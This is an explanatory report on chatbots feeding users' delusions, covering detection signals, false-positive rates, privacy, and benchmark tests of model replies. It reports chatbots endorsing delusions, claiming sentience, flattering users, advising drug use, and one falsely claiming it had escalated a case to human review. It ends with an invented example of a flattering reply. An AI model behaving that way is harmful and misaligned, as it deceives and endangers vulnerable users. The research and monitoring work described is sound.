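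*The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012), by the psychiatrist Joel Gold and the philosopher Ian Gold, describes patients who believed that their daily lives were being broadcast as a reality show. The Golds propose a related theory that everyone has a "suspicion system" for reading social situations and that some people become delusional when it breaks down, according to Scientific American's review of their book. On this theory, grandiosity is a defence, because other people may hesitate to exploit someone important. *The Suspicion System*, another review, compares it to a puffer fish blowing itself up. This could explain why grandiose meditators in the VCE interviews were so often afraid of other people too. In a podcast episode, *Why is AI Making Us Crazy?*, the Golds use the theory to explain why chatbots affect some people some of the time.

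Some researchers dispute the social theories and think a simpler learning mechanism, with no special role for groups, could produce delusions of persecution. Ian Gold also co-wrote *I was trying to save the world*, so that study's social interpretation of meditators' beliefs isn't independent support for his theory.

Even so, the reply a person gets at a moment of doubt can matter under either theory. The Eastern European woman and Ms. A were both still unsure when a teacher or a chatbot encouraged them to go on, and a different answer might have led them to stop and sleep.

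### Insight, illness or both?

Evans doesn't want to call people psychotic just because they hold unusual spiritual beliefs. Like the philosopher William James, who judged religious experiences by their "fruits", he asks whether an encounter with an apparently awakened AI leads a person to flourish. Some users say they feel less lonely or understand themselves better, while others feel damaged. Evans sees the same range of outcomes after psychedelic drugs, and suggests that AI users could benefit from something like psychedelic "integration", in which people get help making sense of a drug experience afterwards.

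The test is fair to people whose beliefs do them no harm, but it is slow. Lindahl and colleagues found the same weakness when meditation teachers relied on later benefit. Paul's case shows how ambiguous the results can be. He says AI both contributed to his crisis and helped him through it. He has since used it to launch more than 160 websites containing over a million words. Evans asks whether this is mania or guidance through a spiritual emergency. Nobody could tell from the websites without also knowing how Paul sleeps and gets on with other people.

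Pollak thinks psychiatrists are wrong to study only the users who become delusional. He argues that a far larger group has revelatory experiences with chatbots that come nowhere near a diagnosis, and that the chatbots' affirmation, fluency and memory affect both groups. He suspects that many of these people are enjoying their first long intellectual exploration in years and mistake the thrill for a revelation. He proposes a continuum of "epistemic drift" that runs from pleasant and even useful distortions to ones that require hospital treatment.

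Surveys of meditators make this picture credible, since many report powerful insights and most find them pleasant. But a range of severity doesn't show that people move from the mild end to the severe end. Harmless revelations might be an early stage of delusion in some users and unrelated to it in most. Pollak's SAIPIENT study of how people use AI for spiritual purposes has reached the analysis stage. He hopes research on contemplative practice and its adverse effects can help designers build safer spiritual guides, which assumes that at least some of the findings transfer.

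Clinicians disagree about whether AI psychosis is a distinct condition, and Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides. One argument for recognising it is practical, since a name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and agreed criteria would let researchers count cases consistently. Another is that the reported cases look unusual. Patients with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force is intruding on them, while some chatbot users welcome being directed. People have long had delusions about technology, but earlier technology couldn't help them elaborate those delusions.

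However, existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder may already cover these episodes, with the chatbot as one of several sources of stress. The name also implies that AI is the cause, and could draw attention away from users who have mania without psychosis, become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or have a worsening eating disorder. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open but argue that doctors and companies should act before it is settled.

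Part of the disagreement disappears if a chatbot can trigger an illness without being its only cause. Chancellor, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, says that AI can start the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the medical centre's head of psychiatry similarly compares chatbots to other triggers, such as a strong drug or a bereavement. A doctor can treat a manic patient whichever of these views is right, but researchers need to define the problem before they can measure how common it is.

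### Which findings transfer

The general warning signs from meditation research apply well to chatbot users. Lost sleep, loss of doubt, trouble managing daily life and a change for the worse also appear in the case reports on chatbot users, and none of these signs depends on what set off the episode. Signs specific to meditation, such as seeing lights or feeling surges of energy, are much less useful.

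The focus on whether someone needs help also applies well to chatbot users, because no one has to decide whether the chatbot caused the belief. A user who believes an AI is conscious but is sleeping and working normally may need nothing, while a user with the same belief who has been awake for three nights needs help soon.

Cultural compatibility, one of the eleven criteria in the VCE interviews, is harder to apply. A Zen teacher can say whether a vision is normal in Zen, but a user's private story may not belong to any tradition. Pollak fears that if each user shares a bubble with a chatbot, it will become unclear which community's beliefs should be the standard. Believing that AI systems are already conscious isn't enough to identify a delusion either, since roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought so in a July 2026 YouGov poll that Au Yeung and colleagues cite.

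Rates of adverse effects in meditators are a poor guide to rates in chatbot users, since they vary widely even among meditators. Psychosis is also more likely to coincide by chance with chatbot use than with meditation, because so many people use chatbots. Michigan Medicine cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Some of them would develop psychosis at that age even if the chatbot had no effect.

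Individual risk factors are not much more useful, because neither trauma nor a psychiatric history distinguished the VCE practitioners who had delusion-like beliefs from those who did not. A company that looked only for users with a known history would also miss people like James and Østergaard's student.

A good way to test whether the findings apply would be to follow meditators and heavy chatbot users from before any trouble began. Every week for a year, both groups would report their hours of meditation or chatbot use, sleep, social contact and certainty about unusual beliefs, and the chatbot users would share their logs. Clinicians who didn't know which group a person belonged to would judge who needed help. Researchers could then check whether warning signs found in the meditators also predicted trouble in the chatbot users, and how often those signs appeared in users who didn't need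 help.

The main obstacle is that serious cases are rare. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is right, a sample of 10,000 ordinary users would include only about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The study would have to recruit people at higher risk or measure something more common, such as a steady rise in certainty. As a smaller step, researchers at UCSF and Stanford already plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which could show whether heavy use began before the symptoms. They would also need logs from heavy users who stayed well to learn which signs distinguish the patients.

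## How could a chatbot service detect a user whose beliefs are escalating?

Most of the signs that meditation teachers act on have some counterpart in a chat record, even though the company can't see the user. The table pairs seven of these chat signals with the teachers' criteria. Nobody has tested the seven together as a detector.

| Signal | Teachers' criterion | How it might appear | A harmless explanation |
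|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and night-time use | Duration, control | Sessions grow longer and run past 3 a.m. | Shift work or a deadline |
| Reported sleep | Lost sleep, mania | The user sleeps three hours and feels wonderful. | An exciting holiday |
| Shrinking doubt | Critical attitude | "Is this silly?" becomes "They'll all see." | The user has learned more about the subject. |
| Messages "meant for me" | Delusions | A number plate seems to carry an instruction. | A figure of speech |
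| Withdrawal from others | Functional impairment | The user drops friends who disagree. | Leaving a bad relationship |
| Plans to act | Disruptive behaviour | The user intends to resign or warn the authorities. | A long-planned change of career |
| Failed attempts to stop | Control | The user says goodbye for a week and is back within the hour. | A forgotten question |

Hours of use are the easiest signal to measure, because the company doesn't have to read any messages. A study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had troubling findings about heavy users, according to an article on the lab's website. Safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some OpenAI staff thought the study was too small, and the idea lapsed for months. Hours alone would miss some users whose beliefs are escalating. Of the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, the longest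 has 121,415 messages and the shortest is a single conversation of 125, though that log may not include everything the user wrote.

A chatbot service can learn more from what users write about their sleep than from timestamps, which can show that someone was typing at 4 a.m. but not whether they then slept until noon. Someone with insomnia usually complains about it, while someone who hardly sleeps and feels better than ever may be becoming manic.

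A company could measure doubt by comparing how a user words the same belief over time. People normally become more certain as they learn, but rising confidence is worrying when the only thing added is the chatbot's agreement. The company could also compare how the user responds to contrary evidence. A user who at first asks whether an article disproves the idea may later ask only how to answer it.

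Ideas of reference are hard to find by searching for phrases, partly because a chatbot's replies really are meant for the user. The stronger signal is a user who finds personal messages outside the chat, or who thinks someone is sending hidden messages through the chatbot.

Plans to act are the most urgent signal, since they can lead to harm within hours. They are also relatively concrete, because a plan often includes a place, a date or a sum of money.

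A service can learn as much about a user's escalating beliefs from the chatbot's messages as from the user's. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, first used a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, Chandra and colleagues report, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A company that checked only his messages would have missed this advice, which was the clearest warning sign.

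### What the company would have to ask

Some of the teachers' criteria are hard to judge from text. A user who has stopped going to work can still write fluent messages all night. The chats may not mention drugs, a change of medication or a strange experience that came before the first conversation. They also rarely show whether a belief is normal in the user's family or congregation.

The company can learn about signs outside the chat only by asking. A few plain questions would cover the most important ones: how the person has slept this week, whether they are keeping up with work and meals, and whether anyone close to them is worried. A user may answer wrongly or sincerely think that everything is fine. The question about other people helps here, because an answer like "my wife is frightened, but she doesn't understand" is informative even when the user means it as reassurance.

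Asking users about their psychiatric history would help less. A "yes" may be a reason for extra care, but Torres and the student who thought he could protect Europe from tariffs would both have answered "no".

### Why the content of a belief is a poor signal

Suppose three users write that God has given them a mission. One is about to start work as a missionary, another is drafting a speech for a character in a novel, and the third has been awake for three nights and is packing a car. A detector that looks for grandiose statements would flag all three. It would also flag people with unusual but harmless views, such as someone who believes in telepathy but has a job and sees friends regularly.

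Excluding certain topics can prevent false alarms but miss real cases. In their definition of delusional thinking, Moore and colleagues leave out fiction, role-play and common beliefs such as astrology and the major religions, even if those beliefs may be false. This avoids flagging most believers and novelists, but it could also miss a manic person who describes their mission in ordinary religious language. Users can also come to believe their own fiction, as did the user who came to believe in a character from his or her own mystical texts.

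A detector for the content of beliefs also needs a way to judge whether a claim is false. A person who reports surveillance may be a dissident who is being watched, and an amateur with a new theory is occasionally right. Moore and colleagues required a claim to be impossible or extremely implausible, which avoids flagging many true claims but misses more plausible false beliefs, even when they are ruining someone's life.

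For a company, as for a meditation teacher, whether someone needs help matters more than what they believe. How the user is sleeping, whether they doubt the belief, how isolated they are and what they plan to do therefore deserve more weight than the subject of the belief. The subject can still help a reviewer anticipate what the user might do next.

### Why change over weeks matters more

Almost any message in the table above is harmless by itself. Flagging single messages also produces more false flags for people who write a lot. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a healthy user who sends 1,000 messages a week has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in any given week.

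A service can avoid some of these mistakes by comparing users with their own past behavior. For example, chatting at 3 a.m. is a change for a teacher who used to log off at 10 p.m., but not for a night nurse who has always done it.

Companies now accept that the wider context matters. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. When Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for research on users' wellbeing, it similarly wrote that the need for caution may become clear only over a long conversation.

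The method doesn't work for a new account, which has no history to compare with, and it misses part of the record when someone uses several chatbots. It can also be too slow. Ms. A, the medical professional who hoped to reach her dead brother, was hospitalized after little more than two sleepless nights. A company would therefore have to check for changes daily and treat suicidal thoughts or a dangerous plan as urgent without waiting for a trend.

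### Three weeks in an invented user's chats

Colin, an invented user, is a 46-year-old heating engineer. For months he has sent a chatbot about 15 messages a day, mostly about quotes and invoices, and rarely after 10 p.m.

| Day | What Colin does or writes | What a careful reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He asks why the meters in three houses show the same small surplus. | Nothing unusual |
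| 4 | He wonders whether the pipes draw energy from an unknown source, but adds that this is "probably daft". | An odd idea, with his doubt intact |
| 7 | He sends 120 messages, the last at 2:15 a.m. | The first break from his usual hours |
| 9 | He finds the surplus figure on a receipt and a number plate, and writes that "someone wants me to see it". | A possible idea of reference |
| 11 | He has slept three hours a night since day 7 and has never felt better. | Possible mania |
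| 13 | He says he is taking a week off from the chatbot, and returns after 50 minutes. | A failed attempt to stop |
| 15 | He cancels a visit to his brother, who "would only drag me down". | Withdrawal |
| 17 | He pastes in a physicist's explanation of the surplus and asks only for help rebutting it. | Very little doubt left |
| 19 | He mentions that he has put off two paying jobs. | Trouble at work |
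| 21 | He plans to withdraw his savings and drive through the night to show a government minister his device. | A plan that could hurt him or others within hours |

A detector that compared Colin with his own past could pick up three changes by day 11: he stays online far longer and later, he believes he has found a message meant for him, and he is elated on very little sleep. A detector that searched single messages for strange ideas might flag him on day 4, when he is fine, and one that searched only for danger might not flag him until day 21.

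Day 11 is therefore a good time to ask Colin how he is sleeping and whether anyone is worried about him. Up to day 8, an engineer with a sound hunch about a faulty batch of meters could have produced much the same record. If Colin answers that he has caught up on sleep and his brother has talked him out of the idea, the company may need to do nothing more. By day 17, a trained person should read the conversation. The situation is urgent on day 21 even if his device works, because he is about to drive all night after two weeks of hardly sleeping.

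Colin's case is clearer than real cases because he mentions his sleep, his brother and his jobs without being asked. With a more private man, the only signs would have been the late hours and the fading doubt.

### Most flags would be wrong

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the condition it looks for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

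Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag. With 90% sensitivity, it flags 630 of the 700. With 99% specificity, it also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users.

| Per million users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 630 | 630 |
| True cases missed | 70 | 70 |
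| Other users flagged | 9,993 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 6% | about 39% |

At 99% specificity, the detector flags about 16 people by mistake for each one it flags correctly. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would help a lot, but most flags would still be wrong. If the mistakes fell at random each week, a detector with 99% specificity would flag about 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag fewer healthy users but flag the same novelists and night workers repeatedly.

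A second check helps. Suppose the company asks the flagged users a few questions, and this step keeps 90% of the true cases and clears 95% of the others. That leaves 567 true cases and about 500 false alarms, so slightly more than half of the remaining flags are correct. The gain is smaller if both checks get the same people wrong. Together, the two checks miss 133 of the original 700 true cases.

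Human reviewers could make the second check, but only if the first one produces very few false positives. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's estimate. At 99% specificity, the detector would flag 8.5 million users a week, and reading their chats for ten minutes each would take about 35,000 full-time reviewers. At 99.9%, it would still take more than 5,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with disturbing messages.

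### The 0.07% is also a detector's estimate

OpenAI estimated the 0.07% by applying its own written guide to the signs to conversations, rather than by examining a random sample of users in a clinic. It warned that the number could change materially as its methods improve. It also says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rates. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated the figure, and that it can't separate delusions linked to AI from psychosis in general.

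If the figure is the share of users that the system flagged, then the system wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of users. Its specificity would be at least 99.93%, higher than either detector's in the table. But we can't tell from this figure how many of the system's flags were right or how many ill people it missed.

The true number could therefore be well above or below 700 per million. If two-thirds of OpenAI's flags were wrong and it missed nobody, there would be about 233 true cases per million, and about 2% of the users flagged by the detector with 99% specificity would be true cases. If all of OpenAI's flags were right but it missed half the cases, there would be 1,400 per million, and the share would be about 11%. The 6% figure illustrates the problem and is not an estimate of a real system's accuracy.

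In all of these cases, most of the people flagged would be well. The first response to a flag should therefore be harmless to a healthy person, such as asking about sleep or switching to a more careful model. OpenAI reports that it already routes sensitive conversations to safer models. A company should have much stronger evidence than a flag before it tells a relative or suspends an account, because otherwise most of the people affected would be healthy.

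### What detectors can do now

Moore and colleagues' tool for labelling chat logs has some of the most detailed published accuracy figures. It scores each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fits a description, and for most descriptions a score of 7 or higher counts as a match. The researchers required a 9 for descriptions about harm, accepting more misses to reduce false alarms.

The tool's agreement with the majority of human raters had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.613 on a closely related scale. Since the tool agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, a better model might not improve it much until the raters agree on what they are looking for. The tool's agreement was just 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

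Two researchers read every message that the tool had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. These results are respectable, but they come from the logs of people already known to have been in trouble. Ordinary users write such messages far less often, so a much larger share of the tool's flags would be wrong among them.

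Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review, and state that they did not build it to detect or classify delusional conversations. Without logs from healthy heavy users, nobody can calculate the tool's specificity.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots themselves notice that a user is deteriorating. The researchers wrote 30 messages from an invented user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who slides from mildly odd experiences into psychotic ideas. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models in late 2025. Four trained psychology students then rated when each model began to treat the conversation as a possible mental health problem.

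Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models never did. The best models can evidently detect a gradual decline, but the study can't show how often they would wrongly detect one, because it tested every model on the same deteriorating user. Sterna and colleagues describe Haiku's response as premature. A fair test would need a second script, in which a user starts with the same odd experiences and turns out to be fine.

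Checking the chatbot's replies may be easier than judging the user. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversations in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots' replies by continuing 589 real conversation histories from 18 users who went through delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals.

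If a company finds its chatbot telling a user that they are chosen, it can correct the chatbot without deciding whether the user is ill. If the alarm is false, the user just gets a slightly more sober reply. Checking the chatbot's replies doesn't help with a user whose beliefs are growing despite careful replies, so it can't replace paying attention to what users say about their sleep and plans.

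### What the companies monitor

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when many of the 2025 cases began, OpenAI was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress in conversations. OpenAI's guide to the signs of distress now covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signals such as isolated delusions.

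In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. A model writes them only in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In the company's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They are close to what a detector of gradual change would need, but they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber security as possible extensions, and doesn't mention delusions.

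Anthropic runs a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for suicidal thoughts and shows a banner with helplines when it detects them. The model also flags fiction about suicide, but a novelist only sees a banner, so a company can accept many false alarms when the response is this mild. For delusions, Anthropic describes training its models to be less sycophantic but doesn't describe an equivalent scanner. *The Decoder*, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has also searched Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, such as Claude agreeing without further questions that a partner is manipulative, and found that severe cases were rare.

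### Privacy, consent and the effect of being flagged

Many people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a doctor. A detector adds to the record of those conversations a guess that the user may be mentally ill. Someone could leak that guess or demand it in a lawsuit, and the user may never learn that it exists.

Users may also not realise that people can read their chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that under a ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data is responsible for informing users. The contractors aren't looking for users in crisis, but users who learn about them from the news will find it harder to believe that safety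 monitoring is for their own good.

Monitoring can also lead users to hide the signs it relies on. One Tibetan Buddhist practitioner hid visions of demons for fear of forced medication, and a user who expects a flag to bring trouble can stop mentioning sleep. For someone who already feels watched, as three of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants did, a sudden notice about monitoring could seem to confirm the belief. Secret monitoring would be worse, because the suspicion would then be correct. It would be better to explain the system to everyone when they sign up, so that the chatbot can later ask about sleep without bringing up monitoring.

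OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact, who has to accept. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and a trained reviewer looks at the case, ideally within an hour. The contact then gets a brief message without a transcript.

The feature covers only self-harm, but a version for mania would be worth trying. While well, someone with bipolar disorder could ask the service to contact their sister after three nights of almost no sleep. This would miss people like the student, who had no reason to expect an illness. Users can also remove their contact at any time, and someone who has begun to suspect their family may do so. Delaying the removal by a few days would help, if the user had agreed to this beforehand.

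OpenAI sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. Bans are reasonable when other people are in danger, but losing an account may not calm someone who is deluded. Many of the people in the Stanford logs feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and one man wanted revenge because he thought this had already happened. A banned user can also move to another service, where no one will know about the earlier warnings. If a ban is necessary, a person should contact the user when it happens.

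A direct complaint is much better evidence than an automatic flag, because few healthy people write to a company to report that its chatbot has made them or a family member delusional. Most of the false-positive problem with detectors therefore doesn't apply. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. It replied that it had sent the case for human review, which it had no ability to do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about severe psychological harm, and they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. Before building a better detector, a company could make sure that a trained person reads complaints like his.

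## How should a chatbot respond to such a user?

When Colin writes that a number plate carries a message for him, the chatbot has to reply within seconds, before anyone at the company could read the conversation. Researchers have tested replies to users like him by replaying real conversations, having a second model play the user, and sending many models the same script. The best models in these tests do far better than GPT-4o did. But the tests measure only what a chatbot writes, so they can't show how its replies affect users.

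### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval*, by the Stanford-led team behind the chat-log study, tests models on 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users. The excerpts average about 19 messages, and some test more than one behaviour, so there are 677 tests in all. The model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. For the next message, the researchers return to the original conversation, so the model's reply never affects what the user writes.

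| Share of replies that… | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| endorsed a delusion | 85% | 37% | 62% | 32% | 12% | 1% |
| claimed or hinted at sentience | 81% | 45% | 66% | 50% | 27% | 14% |
| praised or encouraged the user | 98% | 89% | 77% | 83% | 74% | 62% |
| discouraged self-harm | 28% | 30% | 37% | 37% | 47% | 70% |
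| discouraged violence | 19% | 7% | 21% | 15% | 16% | 51% |

For each behaviour, the researchers chose excerpts in which it was especially common, so these figures are much higher than they would be in ordinary chats. This also makes the original chatbots look worse than they were, because a chatbot that gave an unusually bad reply will usually give a better one on a second attempt. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers ran it again. The fairest way to measure progress is therefore to compare the newer models with GPT-4o's second run.

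By that measure, GPT-5.4 is a large improvement. An OpenAI model did the judging, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, since the same judge was hard on GPT-4o. Even so, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence in only about half of its replies. (The ideal figure is below 100%, because some messages in those excerpts may be about other things.)

A chatbot can avoid harmful replies without helping the user. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, endorsed delusions in only 9% of its replies, but it discouraged self-harm in just 6%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. A larger Qwen model's reasoning often justified its replies as fiction or role-play. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative"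 the user's love made it alive. This justification would be reasonable if the user also thought of the conversation as a story.

Long conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. The test left out memory features, which could make replies in real chats even worse.

### Playing the user

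Most researchers send messages to a model through an API, a connection meant for software developers, because it is quick and cheap. Ordinary users type into an app, which may add hidden instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two. A model called Kimi K2 played a user with grandiose, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team ran 14 scenarios with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations with 20 replies each.

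In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more often than it disagreed. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, where it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour. *DelusionEval* also tested models through an API, so its figures may not match what people see in an app.

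A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, and by early October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a 3 October update to ChatGPT reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. This update may explain part of the reversal. A company can evidently improve such replies within weeks, but it could make them worse as quickly.

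One conversation shows the limits of a simulated user. After GPT-5 repeatedly suggested getting help, the user said they were calling a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, and finally at the hospital. They kept chatting throughout, and GPT-5 replied as if this were normal. Few real people would behave like this, and GPT-5 had no way to check whether any of it was true.

### Thirty days with the same script

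In their 30-day test of 15 models, Sterna and colleagues found four patterns.

| Pattern | Models | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raised mental health on day 3 and told the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days |
| Recognition without stepping back | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Raised mental health on days 7 and 14, but never suggested a break from the chatbot |
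| Late and unsteady recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Raised mental health only between days 21 and 26 |
| Building the delusion together | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never consistently treated it as a mental health problem, and became more supportive as the user got worse |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which don't fit any of these, brought up mental health on days 5 and 6 and advised the user to step away on more than 20 days. Opus 4.5 also stayed warm while doing this, which makes it the most promising example in the study. However, agreement among raters about how supportive the replies were was low.

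Sterna and colleagues criticize GPT-5.1 for offering itself as the user's helper when the chatbot was already part of his delusion, and Haiku 4.5 for sending the user away before helping him examine his ideas. A chatbot can probably avoid both mistakes by continuing the conversation but shifting its focus from the belief to the user's condition.

The study can't show whether that would work, because the user follows a script regardless of how the model replies. Each model also had only one conversation. The script is about surveillance, at least in its first half, so the user is uneasy from the start, and a user who feels wonderful may be much harder to persuade.

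### Models released since

The newest models in these tests already have successors, and the companies have published only partial information about those. OpenAI has had a test set for signs of delusions, psychosis and mania since October 2025, but the company wrote the test and decides what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in difficult conversations where the danger becomes clear only from the wider context. Those conversations are about self-harm and violence, and a model could do well on them while still encouraging a cheerful user who believes he has invented a free-energy device.

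Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at replying to people who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the app's instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. Other companies that build on these models have to write their own instructions, so their users may not get the same protection.

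Scores on general mental-health questions haven't risen steadily either. On *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental-health conversations taken from a larger medical test, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, below the 0.620 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The gap is small, but it gives companies a reason to test every new release on delusional conversations, and to do so in the app people use.

### A graded response

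What helped meditators in trouble suggests that a chatbot could start gently and become more direct as the signs get worse. The levels below are a judgment based on meditation teachers' practice, and no trial has tested them on chatbot users.

| What the chat shows | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| An odd idea that the user still doubts, with normal sleep | Answer honestly, without flattery or talk of illness. |
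| Growing certainty, late nights, messages "meant for me" | Stop developing the idea, ask about sleep, and suggest stopping for the night. |
| Elation on little sleep, or no doubt left | Put the belief aside, and urge the user to see a doctor promptly and tell a particular person. |
| Suicidal thoughts, or a plan that could hurt someone | Direct the user to emergency or crisis help, and discuss only the immediate danger. |

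The first step, at every level, is to **stop adding to the belief**. The chatbot shouldn't praise the user's special insight, supply new details or help the user rebut a physicist. If it encouraged the idea earlier, it should say that doing so was wrong. This step has the most direct support, since chat logs show chatbots extending users' ideas and Chandra's model shows how selective agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. The chatbot also has to maintain its position. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a test in which models under user pressure typically gave up their positions within a handful of replies. The idea that the user's certainty will fall once the chatbot stops agreeing is only an inference, and with a full delusion it may not fall.

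The chatbot should **leave open whether the experience is holy or a symptom of illness**. Meditation teachers could take a student off a retreat without deciding which it was, and either answer can backfire with someone who believes he is a messiah. We don't know whether this approach works as well in a chat. It also applies only to questions the chatbot can't settle. If Colin asks whether three meters with the same small surplus prove there is a new source of energy, the chatbot should say no.

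**Asking about sleep, food, contact with other people and plans** can reveal the warning signs that meditators and chatbot users share, whatever the user believes. Nobody has shown that asking improves the outcome, but it does little harm to a healthy person. One or two questions at a time are enough, because a long list would feel like an interrogation.

To **invite doubt without arguing**, the chatbot can ask what else might explain the facts, or what the user would expect to see if the idea were wrong. Therapists and patients examine evidence together in this way in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, and Sterna and colleagues cite treatment guidelines that make it central to weakening a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that therapists use similar exercises to examine what a chatbot has told the patient. But a trained therapist does this over many sessions with someone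 who has agreed to treatment, so it is an inference that chatbots should use the same approach. The chatbot could also suggest that another engineer check the meters, since Colin might keep rephrasing a question to a chatbot until he gets the answer he wants. If he has no doubt left, more questions about the evidence will probably prolong the debate.

**Suggesting a pause** has indirect support from both fields. Most meditators in the VCE project said they improved when they practised less, although other things often changed too. In *DelusionEval*, longer conversations led to worse replies. A pause also gives the user a chance to sleep, so the chatbot should suggest one that lasts at least until morning.

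The chatbot should then **help the user reach a trusted person**. Relatives were often the ones who got deluded meditators into care, and a user absorbed in a chatbot may not feel lonely enough to look for company. Naming someone the user has mentioned is therefore better than recommending "talking to someone". OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact, and ChatGPT could do the same for a user who hasn't slept. A friend, doctor or priest may be a better choice if the user is afraid of his family.

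Finally, the chatbot should **move to crisis help when there is danger**. Meditation teachers always treated suicidal thoughts as a problem, but a user who believes he has a mission may be in danger without wanting to die. The chatbot should ask what he feels called upon to do, whether he is alone, and whether he is about to drive. It should give the local emergency number and ask him to call now or get someone nearby to do it. It must not suggest that it has called anyone unless it has.

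### Three replies to Colin

Suppose that on day 11 Colin writes that someone has chosen him to give the world free energy, and that he has slept only three hours but has never felt better.

An agreeing reply might be, "This is extraordinary, Colin. Thousands of engineers have looked at those meters, and you're the one who saw it. I don't think that's a coincidence. Shall we draft your letter to the minister?" The reply is friendly, and he will probably keep talking, which gives the service a chance to notice that he is getting worse. But it is otherwise harmful, because it gives him a new reason to think he is special, proposes a first step in his mission, and doesn't mention his lack of sleep.

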